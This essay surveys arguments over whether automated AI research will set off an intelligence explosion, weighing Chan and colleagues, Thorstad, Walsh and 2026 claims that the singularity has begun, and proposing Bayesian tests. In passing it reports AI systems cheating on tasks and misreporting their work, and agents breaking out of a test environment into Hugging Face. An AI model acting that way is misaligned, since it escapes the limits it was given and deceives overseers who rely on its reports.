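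*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the AI company Anthropic, uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. It says that "We are not there yet" and that this outcome is not inevitable. Anthropic's model, Claude, writes most of the code and runs experiments toward goals that people set, but people still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

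Favaro and Clark argue that AI progress would keep speeding up even if machines never developed good research judgment, because machines can take over the routine work that produces most of it. They describe that work as incremental: researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Their argument is a reply to the objection that choosing problems is the part of research that matters.

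The essay also cites Amdahl's law, which limits that speed-up. If people keep 5% of the work and the other 95% takes no time at all, the whole process runs at most 20 times faster. To go further, people would have to work faster or hand over more of their share. Anthropic has already had a mild form of this problem. Once Claude was writing so much of the code, reviewing it became a bottleneck. The essay describes three possible futures and treats as most likely the one in which people still set the direction while AI does most of the development. It treats a stall in progress as unlikely but possible.

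*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published on 28 September, is the fullest recent statement of the argument. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

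They say this has not happened. They describe progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady, and an explosion would be a break from that. AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and the best can do research tasks that take experts hours to days. They also cheat on tasks, misreport their work and sometimes fail at debugging that experienced researchers can do. Productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, they write, but newer systems are "likely approaching" it. Past that threshold, AI could keep speeding up AI progress even if companies added no more people or computing power.

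In the first half of their mechanism, AI systems enlarge the research workforce. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. Their estimate allows for an error of a factor of ten either way. It also assumes that a system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, which could be wrong. In the second half, this workforce builds better systems, which enlarge the workforce again.

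They then ask what could hold the loop back and say how good the evidence is on each point:

| Possible obstacle | Evidence according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Probably would not prevent an explosion, but the data are limited and the models simplified |
| Computing power for experiments | Mixed |
| Training data | Varies by field; AI research can test its own ideas quickly, biology often cannot |
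| Tasks that are hard to automate | Indirect evidence that fast automation could overcome them |
| Slow steps, such as training runs of three months or more | No direct evidence |

The ratio r accounts for diminishing returns by comparing the growth of the research workforce with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If r is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does all the research. Central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of them the 90% range extends below 1. The estimates come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress credited to research may be due to that growth.

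If r stays near the central estimates and nothing else gets in the way, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before (p = 1.39 in the report's growth equation). Starting from today's doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. The same equation reaches infinity at about 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up falls close to the point where the equation stops making sense. The report warns that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few percent a year.

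They conclude only that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion and that it is consistent with the evidence so far. They don't estimate how likely an explosion is. They are more confident about automation, which they expect to cover most AI research within a few years and possibly all of it.

### What would test it

If the central estimates are right, once AI takes over all of the research, the doubling time for software efficiency should fall from 4.5 months to about 3.4, then 2.6, then 2, all within a year. Growth in computing power over the same period could also produce a speed-up, so investigators would have to allow for it. If AI did all the research and the doubling time stayed at 4.5 months or grew longer, the feedback would be too weak to support the argument.

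The time between generations of AI systems should shrink too. Ord shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a finite date unless the time each cycle of improvement takes falls rapidly towards zero. If a new generation always takes three months to train, there can be only four a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because each generation might improve on the last by a larger factor, but it would stay finite at every date. If the proportionality thesis is true, the size of the improvements should also not shrink from one generation to the next. If Yudkowsky is right about a single system pulling ahead, the gap between the leading company and its rivals should widen as its own systems take over the research.

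Outsiders cannot yet track most of these measures. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that the existing evidence is insufficient to forecast where automated AI research is heading. Almost all of that evidence comes from what companies choose to release. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on the share of research that AI does and on the pace of progress. They concede that it is hard to define exactly when an intelligence explosion has begun.

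Their paper cites some tentative extrapolations that by the middle of 2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months. If AI still cannot do that by then, automation is behind that forecast and the feedback loop remains untested. If it can, and the pace of AI progress has not changed, defenders of the argument will have to identify what is holding progress back.

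## The argument that a singularity is unlikely

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes how fast, and for how long, machine intelligence would grow once machines could improve themselves. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, which the journal *Philosophical Studies* published online in 2024, he accepts for the sake of argument that machines will match human intelligence and that "general intelligence" is a meaningful quantity, though some sceptics deny one or both of these claims.

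In the version of the singularity hypothesis that Thorstad disputes, the growth of machine intelligence keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth is often too slow for that. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years with a doubling every two years. Most defenders therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt growth of this kind, then argues that Chalmers and Bostrom do not overcome them.

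### The burden of proof

His first reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence for it. It is therefore not enough to show that an explosion is physically possible, or that a few considerations point towards it.

This argument supports low confidence in an intelligence explosion but does not rule one out, and Thorstad says outright that his reasons do not make one physically impossible. The 2022 working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad considers the hypothesis unlikely unless stronger evidence emerges. He also writes that the hypothesis's falsity "should be uncontroversial", which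 goes further than his argument.

People disagree about how low the starting probability should be. A commenter under *Summary*, a forum post about the paper, replies that world output has grown hyperbolically over the long run, so it would not be extraordinary for that to continue. But the pattern broke in the 1960s, which weakens the reply. Expert opinion puts the probability somewhere between Thorstad's view and the commenter's. Shah and colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines reaching a high level of intelligence. Starting from 20%, evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming than if it isn't would raise the probability to 50%. Opinions about something nobody has observed are poor evidence, but they suggest that the burden of proof is lighter than Thorstad makes it.

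### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. The first fish caught live in shallow water and bite easily. The rest are deeper and warier, so each catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

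The main evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* These four economists treat growth as the product of two terms:

growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers. If growth stays the same while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor. In the paper's best-known case, Moore's law, chip density kept doubling about every two years, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell in every industry, product and group of firms the paper examined.

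The study shows that steady progress has needed ever more researchers, but not what would happen if progress also increased the supply of researchers. A better AI system could add to that supply by doing AI research itself, unlike a denser chip, which doesn't create more chip engineers.

Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled more than 21 times while research effort rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14% more research than the last. But if each doubling had also doubled the amount of research being done, the next would have taken only 57% as long (1.14 divided by 2). That corresponds to p of about 1.8 in the growth equation, which is hyperbolic growth. Diminishing returns prevent acceleration only if the research needed for each doubling rises faster than the research available, and whether that is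 true of AI has to be measured.

### When the researchers are machines

Thorstad anticipates the reply that machine researchers might escape diminishing returns. Human research slows down partly because people struggle to keep up with a growing body of knowledge, and he accepts that machines would keep up better. But he argues that easy ideas also run out, and that this is a feature of the problem being studied, so it would happen whoever does the research.

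He is right about that, but the best reply, from the commenter under *Summary*, is that the research output of AI systems could grow faster than the difficulty of improving them, even if ideas don't get easier to find. Human research effort on chips grew by about 7% a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI software efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months. If doubling efficiency allows twice as many copies to run on the same chips, a machine workforce would grow more than sixfold a year. That pace might not last, since human researchers and growing stocks of chips currently help to sustain it.

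*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds both forces into a model with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers. In the long run, the growth of research capacity is limited by the slower of two processes: the growth of effective computing power and the shrinking of the set of tasks that only people can do. Millions of extra copies of an AI would therefore achieve little if that set stopped shrinking.

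Another dispute is whether copies of an AI count as extra researchers. In *rebooting the singularity*, a co-author of Tom Davidson's presents their joint reply to recent sceptics. The reply relies on the assumption that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective computing power. A critic objects that doubling a chatbot's thinking time does not make its answers twice as good, and that identical copies share the same blind spots. The co-author responds with the example of a talented engineer called Ava. A company that keeps hiring has to take less able people, but the thousandth copy of Ava is as able as the first, and the copies can work on different tasks. The critic accepts this for a few copies, but thinks that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would suffer from groupthink, because science depends on disagreement.

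Neither side offers a measurement. The answer matters most when ideas are quickly getting harder to find. If doubling the copies raised research output by only 50%, progress would still accelerate in a field where each doubling takes 14% more research than the last, but it would slow down in one where each doubling takes 60% more.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A bottleneck is an input that stays scarce and limits the whole process, however plentiful the other inputs become. Thorstad applies Amdahl's law to an algorithm. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of it, the whole runs at most ten times faster. He suspects that some parts of AI have little room left for improvement, because researchers have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for decades. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which could not plausibly all become thousands of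 times more efficient overnight.

The reply about machine labour is weaker against this objection than against the one about ideas, because adding researchers does not remove a shortage of something else. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that self-improvement dies out if research labour cannot replace computing power. But a bottleneck may stop the acceleration only after a large speed-up. In Thorstad's example, the process still runs up to ten times faster. If AI research ran ten times faster for a year, it would make ten years of progress in that year, which would be an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it.

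His fourth reason is that growth runs into physical limits. More transistors in the same area need more energy and give off more heat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Many forecasters expected Moore's law to end in the 2020s, and most of the others thought it already had. Such limits rule out endless growth, but we cannot infer from them whether growth would stop after another tenfold improvement or a millionfold one. They also constrain chips more directly than software.

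Thorstad concedes that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His objections concern growth through many orders of magnitude, so someone could accept all of them and still expect a burst of several years' progress in a few months.

### A 33-million-fold increase

The most advanced chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years. Most people find that absurd, and Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. Exponential growth in intelligence would then require faster-than-exponential growth in computing power.

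A defender of the singularity hypothesis could insist that machine intelligence did, in some sense, rise 33-million-fold. Thorstad replies that the defender would then have to define intelligence so that the figure makes sense, and explain why another thousandfold increase would give machines almost godlike powers when the 33-million-fold increase did not.

He also cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Part of this pattern comes from the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent, and one with an 800-point lead a hundred times as much. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential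 rise in the odds of winning. The pattern is not just an artefact, because other measures, such as how many days ahead a forecast remains useful, do not have this property.

The objection works against predictions that intelligence itself will multiply a thousandfold, but it is weaker against predictions about research output. The commenter under *Summary* thinks the best arguments concern the falling price of a year's worth of research work. Machines that did a thousand times as much research as people do could have enormous consequences even if none of them were a thousand times as intelligent as a person. The objection also works against predictions about research output if further progress depends on insights that no number of ordinary researchers would have.

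### Turing and Moore's law as evidence

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad calls this the "observational argument" and makes two objections to it.

One objection is that the example covers a single moment at the start of computing, so sceptics can accept it and still expect later gains to shrink. The other is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design things. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Restricting the argument to design ability does not fix it, since Turing's machines could not design anything, and his lead over an average person in design ability was not obviously small. The Turing example therefore fails, but better evidence could still support the thesis.

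Bostrom's hyperbolic model assumes that a system becomes easier to improve as it becomes more intelligent. He cited Moore's law as evidence, arguing that the assumption followed if the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replied that effort had risen eighteenfold, and that capacity is not the same as intelligence.

The first correction makes little difference, lowering p from 2 in Bostrom's model to about 1.8. Chip density rose about three-million-fold over the period while total effort rose eighteenfold, so the effort needed to add each further transistor still fell enormously. Thorstad's conclusion that the corrected history would not support even exponential growth therefore depends on his second point, that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

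### Walsh's objections

Walsh expects superhuman AI but not runaway improvement. He also argues from diminishing returns and, like Chalmers, gives an example in which the gains halve with each generation, so that intelligence levels off. Not every pattern of shrinking gains has such a ceiling. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up without limit, although it takes over 12,000 generations for the total to reach 10. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that even these gains would produce an infinity at a finite date if the time between generations shrank slightly faster than the gains. Shrinking gains alone therefore don't rule out a singularity, because the outcome depends on how fast they shrink and how quickly the next generation arrives.

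Walsh thinks it is a mistake to equate being good at a task with being good at improving one's ability to learn. In 2016, he pointed out that people had made every advance in deep learning, the method behind current AI. That is no longer entirely true, because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. But he was right that people find it much easier to get better at one task than to get better at learning in general, and automating research tasks does not prove that improving at learning in general will be easier for machines.

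His other objections are more general:

- Speed is not intelligence, since a dog that thought faster still could not play chess. This counts against arguments from faster chips alone, but not against machines that can already do research.
- Human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, so nothing special need happen when machines pass it. Defenders can answer that the threshold matters because that is where machines can replace human researchers.
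- Intelligence may have limits, imposed by physics or by complexity itself. Walsh admits that people need not be anywhere near them.
- Some problems are too hard for any realistic computer, and some are unsolvable even in principle. He concedes that approximate methods often work well on hard problems in practice.

### A forecast that AI peaked in 2024

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, tried to settle the question with data. They modelled the history of AI as a sum of S-shaped curves, one for each wave of technology:

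L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here a₀ is a starting value, aᵢ is the ceiling of wave i, mᵢ is its midpoint, when it grows fastest, and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. They fitted the formula to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and found three waves, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and mid-2024. In a separate fit to AI preprints, the midpoint was in late 2024. Without a fundamental breakthrough, they expect the current wave to fade between 2035 and 2040, and they conclude that no singularity is coming in the foreseeable future.

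The curve fits better than a plain exponential, but another model fits the total count almost as well. The log-periodic power law, which physicists use to describe growth that accelerates towards a critical date, scored 168.9 against the curve's 168.6 on a standard test that penalises complicated models, where lower is better. Its average percentage error was larger, at 15% against 3%. The data also stop in 2023, before the supposed peak, so the levelling-off comes from the formula rather than from observation. The ceilings do not clearly favour the sceptics either, because they rise from 15 systems to 63 to 1,665, and a fourth wave could continue the acceleration, as Kurzweil would expect.

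AI ability did not visibly stall after 2024, and Chan and colleagues still described progress as largely steady in September 2026. This is evidence against the forecast if it is read as predicting a peak in ability. However, Jin and colleagues counted systems and papers, which does not directly measure ability, since one breakthrough can matter more than a hundred minor releases.

The forecast has hardly been tested yet. An S-curve is almost straight near its midpoint, so the fitted curve predicts that in October 2026 new systems will be appearing only about 7% more slowly than at the peak. At the start of 2030, it predicts that new systems will be appearing about a third more slowly than at their peak, and new papers almost half as fast as at theirs. If the rates at which new systems and papers appear are both still rising by then, the fitted curve is wrong, unless a breakthrough has started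 a fourth wave.

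## The claim that it has already begun, and how such a claim can be tested

Between June 2025 and October 2026, leading figures at four AI companies and the founders of a payments firm said that the singularity had begun or was near. They used the word in different senses, most of them weaker than Good's or Vinge's.

### Who said it, and on what grounds

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the claim twice. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that the takeoff had started. He described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from an AI system that updates its own code with full autonomy, as Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained*. On a podcast released on 25 July 2026, he dropped the qualification: "We are now, like, in the singularity." He still pictured a single exponential curve with no tipping point. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026)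 observes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that on this view people stay in control and daily life looks normal, so every new ability can pass for another sign that the change has come. That makes the claim very hard to refute. An exponential curve without a break also supports only the accelerating change thesis.

Elon Musk had posted "We are in the Singularity" three days earlier, in reply to a post about recent AI advances. He had been making similar remarks since January, including one about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, he based the claim on AI systems having hacked into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics. The best-known hack had happened that month. While trying to do well on an OpenAI test, agents broke out of their closed test environment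 and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. On 20 May 2026 he said that people looking back would realise "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity", as quoted in *AI Radar #27*. He called the current progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal. Since he was predicting how people will later see 2026, nothing that happened that year could prove him wrong. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

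Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, gave an exact start date of 1 January. Patrick spoke of "day 119 of the singularity" at a company event in the spring, which Stripe published as *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. In August the brothers repeated the date in a letter to investors, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) made public. They used "singularity" to mean a large change in long-run trends, and their example was a huge increase in the rate at which people start new firms. Gizmodo's *what if this was how you found out the singularity has begun* complains that this is the only meaningful evidence in the letter. The evidence is thin, and cheap AI tools could make it easier to start a small firm without AI speeding up its own development. But the Collisons at least named a date and a quantity that others can check.

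*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) makes the most detailed case for this claim. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October that the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". He said AI systems had supplied core insights for proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, and biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates. He added that AI systems could increasingly run laboratory equipment, and that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He expects all of science to speed up in the coming years, so the main effect he predicts has yet to appear.

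Clark quoted Vinge's definition, but Vinge required greater-than-human intelligence, and Clark's own earlier statements put Good's loop in the future. In May, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) gave a probability of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor with no human involved. Less than three weeks before the lecture, Clark, Chan and their colleagues had written in a joint paper that no intelligence explosion had happened. Clark's claim that the singularity has begun is consistent with these statements only if he means something milder than an intelligence explosion.

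### What other researchers answered

Shivam collected three replies to Altman's claim, all given to Business Insider. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed it, because a month before the podcast Altman had said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems do not keep learning after their training. He added that it might be impossible to notice the crossing from the inside, as with someone falling into a black hole. Russell's objection is hard to rebut because it uses Altman's own timetable, but it applies only if the singularity means that machines have taken over AI research.

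Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney object in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. A model's billions of internal parameters stay fixed after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was the same afterwards. Making it smarter takes another training run, which people start. Riemer and Peter are right about today's AI, but Good's argument requires only that a machine can design a better successor, even if it cannot change itself while it runs.

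Other answers focused on whether people were still in control. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Fortune that a singularity would involve an AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, saw the same breach as a sign that AI had "slipped from our control" and agreed with Altman. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge expert on computer networks, blamed poor security at both companies. These answers provide little evidence about acceleration, because AI systems that obey every instruction could still set off an intelligence explosion, and a poorly secured test could fail even if the systems involved will never improve themselves.

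Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called the claim "laughable" because AI cannot yet do everything an expert can. He cites ten tasks he devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. These tasks are a fair test of whether superintelligence has arrived, but a poor test of whether machines have begun to speed up AI research, because a machine could do that without being able to write a good screenplay.

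### When an observation counts as evidence

The claim is that advances in AI have begun to speed up further advances, and that progress will keep accelerating. The rival hypothesis is rapid but ordinary progress, in which AI improves at a steady exponential rate, perhaps after speeding up once. An observation supports the claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the rival is.

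Suppose someone initially gives the hypothesis a 5% probability, or odds of 1 to 19. To update on an observation, they multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. If the observation is three times as likely under the hypothesis, the odds become 3 to 19, or about 14%. If it is only 1.1 times as likely, they become 1.1 to 19, or about 5.5%. A single observation would need a ratio of 19 to raise the probability to 50%. Three independent observations with a ratio of 3 each would raise it to about 59%.

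The absence of an expected sign is also evidence. Suppose the hypothesis starts with a probability of 5%, and a sign has a 60% chance of appearing by a certain date if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance otherwise. If the sign appears, the probability rises to 14%. If it doesn't, the odds are multiplied by 40/80, and the probability falls to about 2.6%. Someone who reports only the signs that appeared will therefore overstate the evidence for the hypothesis.

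Most of the evidence in the declarations consists of impressive feats. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) describes six days in late November in which an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture five hours apart. Bauschard warns that nobody has independently checked several of the week's claims, but argues that the pattern is enough: AI produces new knowledge, and people use some of it to build better AI.

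Rapid but ordinary progress also predicts a series of famous results, because a system that improves steadily will solve one difficult problem after another, and each success will be a first. If the chance of several famous results in 2026 were 99% under a singularity and 90% under ordinary progress, the likelihood ratio would be 1.1, which is weak evidence. Even ten independent observations with that ratio would raise a 5% probability of a singularity only to 12%, and proofs from a handful of closely related models are not independent.

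The 90% figure may be too generous, since few people in 2024 expected a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis within two years. If the proof holds up, anyone who had expected to wait decades should conclude that progress is faster than they thought, but not necessarily that it is accelerating. In the growth equation, a high constant c explains the result as well as an exponent p above 1 does. Bauschard thinks the most important fact is that only three months separated a partial result on the problem from the claimed full proof, but a single interval can't show acceleration without an earlier one to compare it with.

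A feat is better evidence if people named it beforehand and said how likely it was on each view. Bauschard cites a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky that, for decades, the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign. This removes the suspicion that someone picked the example afterwards. However, they named it as a sign of dangerously capable AI, which could arrive on either growth path. A feat would also be better evidence if it sped up AI research. One of Bauschard's examples might do this, because OpenAI reduced the number of steps theoretically needed to multiply matrices, the basic operation of AI computing. But the methods behind earlier records like this have been useless in practice, because they save time only on matrices far larger than anyone uses.

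The feeling of living at a turning point is almost no evidence that the singularity has begun. Its likelihood ratio is about 1, because people would have that feeling in any year of steady exponential growth. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the path ahead looks impossibly steep and the path behind looks flat.

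### How much expert testimony is worth

By the same rule, a declaration by the head of an AI company is strong evidence only if he would have been much less likely to make it had it been false. Company heads stand to gain financially if people believe their products are historic. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, a month after Clark's lecture, and rose 17% above the offer price, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). But company heads also know about models that nobody outside their companies has seen, so their testimony is worth more than an outsider's guess.

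Statements that could go against the speaker's interests are more informative. In July more than 1,100 researchers at the leading companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case automated research begins to compound faster than institutions can track it, but they did not say that this had happened. Paul Christiano, who until 2026 was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave a series of lectures in November, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He expects much faster gains in AI capability within the next year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research. He recommends a slowdown, which would hardly help OpenAI grow, even though he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Testimony like his supports the view that an intelligence explosion is coming and counts slightly against the view that one has already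 begun.

Experts who rely on the same data should not be counted as separate evidence. In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The forecasting group AI Futures Project then moved its forecast date five months earlier and cited METR's findings as its biggest new evidence. Anyone who has already considered METR's estimate learns little more from the revised forecast.

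Expert opinion has also changed quickly. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take another decade to make AI agents really work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) uses him as an example of a wider swing in opinion and asks whether people are reading the evidence correctly. He had good reason to change his mind about coding agents, but such a large change shows how uncertain his first forecast was.

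Surveys reach researchers who have no declaration to defend. In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked authors from two leading machine-learning conferences about a version of Good's argument. In that version, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The researchers rated the chance that the argument is broadly correct:

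| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely | 12% |
| Likely | 17% |
| About even | 21% |
| Unlikely | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 26% |

Half of them therefore gave the argument at least an even chance. When Grace and colleagues repeated the question in late 2023 with 2,778 respondents, the share was slightly over half, so opinion had hardly changed in seven years despite the release of ChatGPT. Only about 15% of those invited to the later survey replied, and machine-learning researchers have no special training in forecasting economic or technological growth. Their answers also predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

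The question is conditional on AI doing nearly all research, which it does not yet do. The answers therefore cannot show whether a singularity has begun, but they can help set a starting point. Someone who thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being right, and that there is a 10% chance AI already does enough of the research to set off the feedback, arrives at the 5% in the example above.

### One acceleration is not enough

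An acceleration seems to be just what the hypothesis predicts, but a process can speed up once and then carry on at its new steady rate. This is a single trend break, whereas hyperbolic growth keeps speeding up. The two can look almost the same for years:

| | Single trend break | Hyperbolic growth (p = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 6 months | 8.5 months |
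| Third doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| Time to reach 16 times the start | 30 months | 31 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6 months | 3 months |
| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 2.1 months |

Both processes reach 16 times their starting level within a month of each other, and until then their levels differ by at most about 37%. They then separate quickly, and by the end of the third year the first has grown 32-fold and the second 68-fold.

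Two doubling times are not enough to distinguish hyperbolic growth from a single switch to faster exponential growth, because either can produce one drop. Three are not enough if the date of the switch is unknown. Doublings of 12, 8.5 and 6 months look hyperbolic, but a process that switched from 12-month to 6-month doublings partway through the second doubling would produce the same figures. The fourth doubling would differ, taking 4.2 months if growth is hyperbolic and 6 months if there was a single switch. The test therefore needs at least four doublings, or five measurements of the level, and the measurements have to be good. If each has a random error of 5%, the difference between the third and fourth doubling times is about two standard errors, roughly the least that statisticians accept as a real effect. With a fifth doubling, errors of up to about 13% would be tolerable.

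Weaker acceleration takes much longer to detect. At p = 1.1, even with errors of only 5%, the shortening of the doubling times would not be detectable until about the seventh doubling, almost six years after the start.

Current data on AI are noisy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work inside the company, estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).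 Because the size of this first acceleration is so uncertain, nobody can yet tell from the index whether a second one has followed.

The pattern also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single step up at the release of a model called Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged rate. He argues that the unreleased models METR saw rule out that explanation. If he is right, outsiders cannot check the most important points on the curve.

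Some series keep accelerating for reasons unrelated to feedback. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The corresponding doubling times are 7.2, 5.4 and 4 months, which looks like hyperbolic growth. But OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total accelerated as Anthropic's share of it rose, without either company having to speed up. If both kept to their own rates, the doubling time of the total would never fall below Anthropic's 3.6 months.

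In other cases, people measure the wrong quantity. The gaps between Anthropic's leading models shrank from 444 days to 186 and then to 73, according to Forbes figures that Shivam quotes. If the gaps had kept shrinking by the same factor, the company would have released infinitely many models within another two months. Instead the gaps levelled off at about 60 days. A company also decides what to call a new model and when to release it, so release dates are weak evidence of how much better each model is.

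### Five tests

The claim that a singularity has begun can be tested in five ways against the claim that progress is rapid but ordinary. Each test uses observations that are more likely under one claim than under the other.

| Test | More likely if a singularity has begun | More likely if progress is rapid but ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Growth in output leaves its historical range and keeps rising | Growth stays in its historical range, even if AI companies become very large |
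| Feedback strength | Each improvement in AI shortens the time to the next improvement of the same size | AI helps researchers, but improvements of the same size take as long as before, or longer |
| Bottlenecks | Progress speeds up even where chips, data or human judgement stay scarce | Progress slows to the pace of the scarcest input |
| Rate of AI progress, with inputs accounted for | Progress keeps accelerating by more than the growth in computing power, money and staff can explain | Faster progress matches faster-growing inputs, or speeds up once and then holds steady |
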